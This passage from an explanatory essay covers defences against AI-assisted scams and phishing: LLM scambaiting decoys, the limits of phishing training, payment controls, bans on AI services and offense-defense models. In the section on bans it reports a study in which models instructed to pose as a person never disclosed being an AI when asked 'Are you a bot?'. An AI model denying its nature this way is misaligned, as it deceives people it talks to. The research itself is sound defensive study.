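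Gressel and colleagues propose software that follows a whole conversation and looks for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. Scammers make this difficult by changing apps. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes seven weeks of conversations between scammers and Chatterbox, the system that poses as a victim. In 63% of the conversations, the scammer asked to move to another app, usually within the first two dozen messages. Scammers typically gave payment details only after about 70 messages, if at all. By then, the social network where the two had met no longer had access to the chat, and the new app was often WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that the company can't read them. A filter would therefore have to run on the victim's phone.

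### Decoys that waste a scammer's time

Herley suggested creating "phantom targets", which look like promising victims but never pay. They lower the share of targets who are viable, so the attacker has to identify viable targets more accurately to make a profit. For example, a bank could create fake accounts for thieves to break into, or software could reply to scam emails.

*Send to which account?* (2025) describes early automated decoys such as Re:Scam, which answered emails from fixed templates, and Lenny, which kept phone scammers talking by playing recorded clips. LLMs make much better decoys. Chatterbox, which uses an LLM, engaged 568 scammer accounts, and its conversations of ten or more turns averaged 44 messages over nearly eight days. The LLM cost only about $2 a day when the system was busiest, though people also had to approve each new conversation and check the chats regularly.

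Decoy replies waste less of a scammer's money once AI answers them. In the earlier example of the absurd email, the scammer made $15,000 when each reply cost $50 to handle, so 300 decoys would have wiped out the profit. At $1 a reply, it would take 19,900. AI makes decoys cheaper to run too, but somebody has to fund them, while the scammer makes money from talking to people.

AI decoys may still be useful for finding the accounts that receive stolen money, which are scarce even when conversation takes little effort. Chatterbox was built to gather this kind of evidence, not to waste scammers' time. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models encounters between AI scammers and AI decoys. The scammer doesn't know whether it is talking to a decoy or a real victim, and updates its guess after each message. It loses points for conversations with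 decoys, and real victims may pay. If a decoy gets the details of a money mule's account, the scammer loses that account. The scammer starts with 50 accounts and has to stop when they run out.

The table shows the scammer's results before the accounts ran out. Each total is the average profit per contact times the number of contacts. Satyam and colleagues ran the basic version three times.

| Conditions | People and decoys contacted | Average profit per contact | Total profit |
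|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version, three runs | 681 to 1,077 | 24 to 29 points | 16,000 to 29,000 points |
| Scammer's time costs an eighth as much | 543 | 40 points | 22,000 points |
| Same number of decoys among eight times as many people | 3,934 | 52 points | 204,000 points |

When scammers' time cost less, they made more profit per contact, but their total profit didn't clearly rise. They stayed in conversations longer and so revealed more accounts to decoys. When they reached more people and the number of decoys stayed the same, their profit rose about sevenfold or more. The number of decoys would therefore have to grow as quickly as the number of scams.

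In the model, scamming lost money on average only once the decoys' share of all contacts passed a threshold somewhere between 55% and 60%. That is a very large share, and it depends on invented payoffs. Satyam and colleagues also assumed that scammers never replace a lost account and that real victims' payments don't use accounts up. By a rough calculation, each account in the basic version received several victims' payments, whereas Herley says a mule can handle only one or two. If mules are used up that quickly anyway, exposing them does less additional damage than the model suggests.

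Scammers can also learn to spot decoys. They already ask Chatterbox whether it is real, and they asked for a selfie in a fifth of conversations. In the model, the share of decoys that obtained an account fell from 22.9% to 2.4% when scammers became perfect at reading suspicious signs and the decoys didn't improve. When both improved, the decoys did better than before, because Satyam and colleagues assumed that a good enough imitation leaves few suspicious signs.

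### Training people and removing their data

Companies spend a lot on teaching employees to recognise phishing, but two large recent experiments found little benefit. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of test phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of four kinds of training, which appeared whenever they clicked on a test email.

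Training lowered the average click rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of the control group clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it months before.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, tested lectures and interactive exercises on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Neither had a significant effect on how many people clicked on phishing emails or reported them. The click rate was 7% for the easiest emails to recognise and 15% for the hardest, so AI that makes phishing harder to recognise could easily increase clicks by more than training reduces them.

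The results at UC San Diego Health were poor partly because few people studied the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because people who finished a static lesson showed no such improvement. But the interactive lessons took more effort, so finishing one may be a stronger sign that someone is careful.

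A warning just before the attack may work better than a course. In the earlier experiment with AI phone calls, the strongest warning more than halved the caller's success rate, though the participants were playing a role.

People can also try to limit the personal information available to attackers. Heiding and colleagues suggest using AI to find information that is useful to an attacker but not to its owner, so that the owner can delete it. They haven't tested whether this would reduce phishing. The German phishing test gives some reason for doubt, since AI-tailored emails worked well on people with only short public profiles. Deleting half of what is online about someone might still leave enough to tailor an effective email.

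### Stopping the money

Controls on payments work no matter how the criminal persuaded the victim. If a bank holds a large transfer to a new recipient for a day, the victim has time to ask a relative about it. If a bank closes mule accounts quickly, stolen passwords are worth less. These controls also delay honest customers' transfers and wrongly freeze some of their accounts.

Banks have limited reason to stop suspicious payments or look for money mules when the customer made the payment. Satyam and colleagues cite a 2024 US Senate investigation of Zelle, a payment service owned by American banks. When customers authorised a payment to a scammer in 2023, the three largest of those banks reimbursed them only 12% of the time. Banks would have more reason to act if they had to cover more of these losses.

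In the running example, payment controls would have to stop or recover 85% of the money to make the attack unprofitable. Banks froze 58% of the money the FBI asked them to stop in 2025 (see the section on losses), and they can't freeze money from frauds that nobody reports in time. Criminals can also switch to cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash, but these require the victim to do something unusual, which gives a shop assistant or a relative another chance to intervene.

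### Banning criminals from AI services

AI companies can refuse harmful requests and ban the people who make them, which forces attackers to find another account or model. The companies' investigations have also revealed much of what is known about criminal use of AI. But some safeguards are easy to get around. Gressel and colleagues instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a person, then asked each model questions such as "Are you a bot?" 20 times each. No model ever disclosed that it was an AI.

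Bans become much less effective once an open-weight model can do the same job. The research group Epoch AI estimated that these models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). By that estimate, a ban denies a hacker the newest abilities for about half a year. It does even less to stop tailored phishing, which the researchers in Germany produced with small open-weight models that anyone can still download. Bans are therefore most useful against attacks that only the newest models can carry out, such as finding flaws in well-defended software.

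### Does cheap AI favour attack or defence?

Most of these defences fall short of the 85% standard on their own, but several together could meet it. If four defences each stopped 40% of what got past the others, the attacker's takings would fall from 20 cents per person to 2.6 cents, less than the cost of an attempt.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, applies this reasoning to hacking. Suppose an attempt has a chance p of getting past each of n defences, and attackers make N attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

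L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If an attack must get past ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that any of five attempts succeeds is about one in a thousand. Each extra defence lets the defender face 2.3 times as many attempts at the same risk, so 17 more would offset a millionfold increase in attempts. Lohn concludes that a few more defences, or slightly better ones, can offset an enormous growth in attacks.

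This assumes that the defences fail independently, but in fraud they often don't. A victim who trusts a scammer may ignore the spam warning, read out the security code and lie to the bank about the payment. One deception then defeats several defences at once, so adding more of the same kind does little good.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn from failure and can always get past a defence once they have broken it. The number of attempts they need grows only in proportion to the number of defences, so defenders have to catch them while they are trying. In Lohn's example, attackers face 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break. If defenders detect 5% of attempts, the chance that even one of 100,000 attackers gets through is less than 5%. If they detect only 1%, a breach is almost certain. Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn and that defenders repair everything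 after catching one. But fraudsters share scripts, and a failed scam message often has no consequences for the sender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and of attacks on software, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), suggest that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders later. A simplified example shows why this could be true of software. Suppose attackers and defenders independently find the same share of flaws, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers can use 9% of them. This rises to 25% when each side finds half, and falls back to 9% when each finds 90%.

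The argument holds only if defenders keep up with attackers and the defenders' fixes reach everyone. That is plausible for software, because a company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to all its users. The training experiments show that people's willingness to trust a stranger can't be fixed this way, so the argument offers less hope against fraud.

Even with software, defenders may act more slowly than criminals. Heiding and colleagues point out that criminals can profit from AI immediately, while organisations have to change their systems and persuade people to trust new tools. Open-weight models lag behind the best models, which gives defenders some time if AI companies let them use the best models and keep criminals out. By Epoch AI's estimate, defenders have about six or seven months to find the flaws that a new model can uncover and get the repairs onto people's computers.
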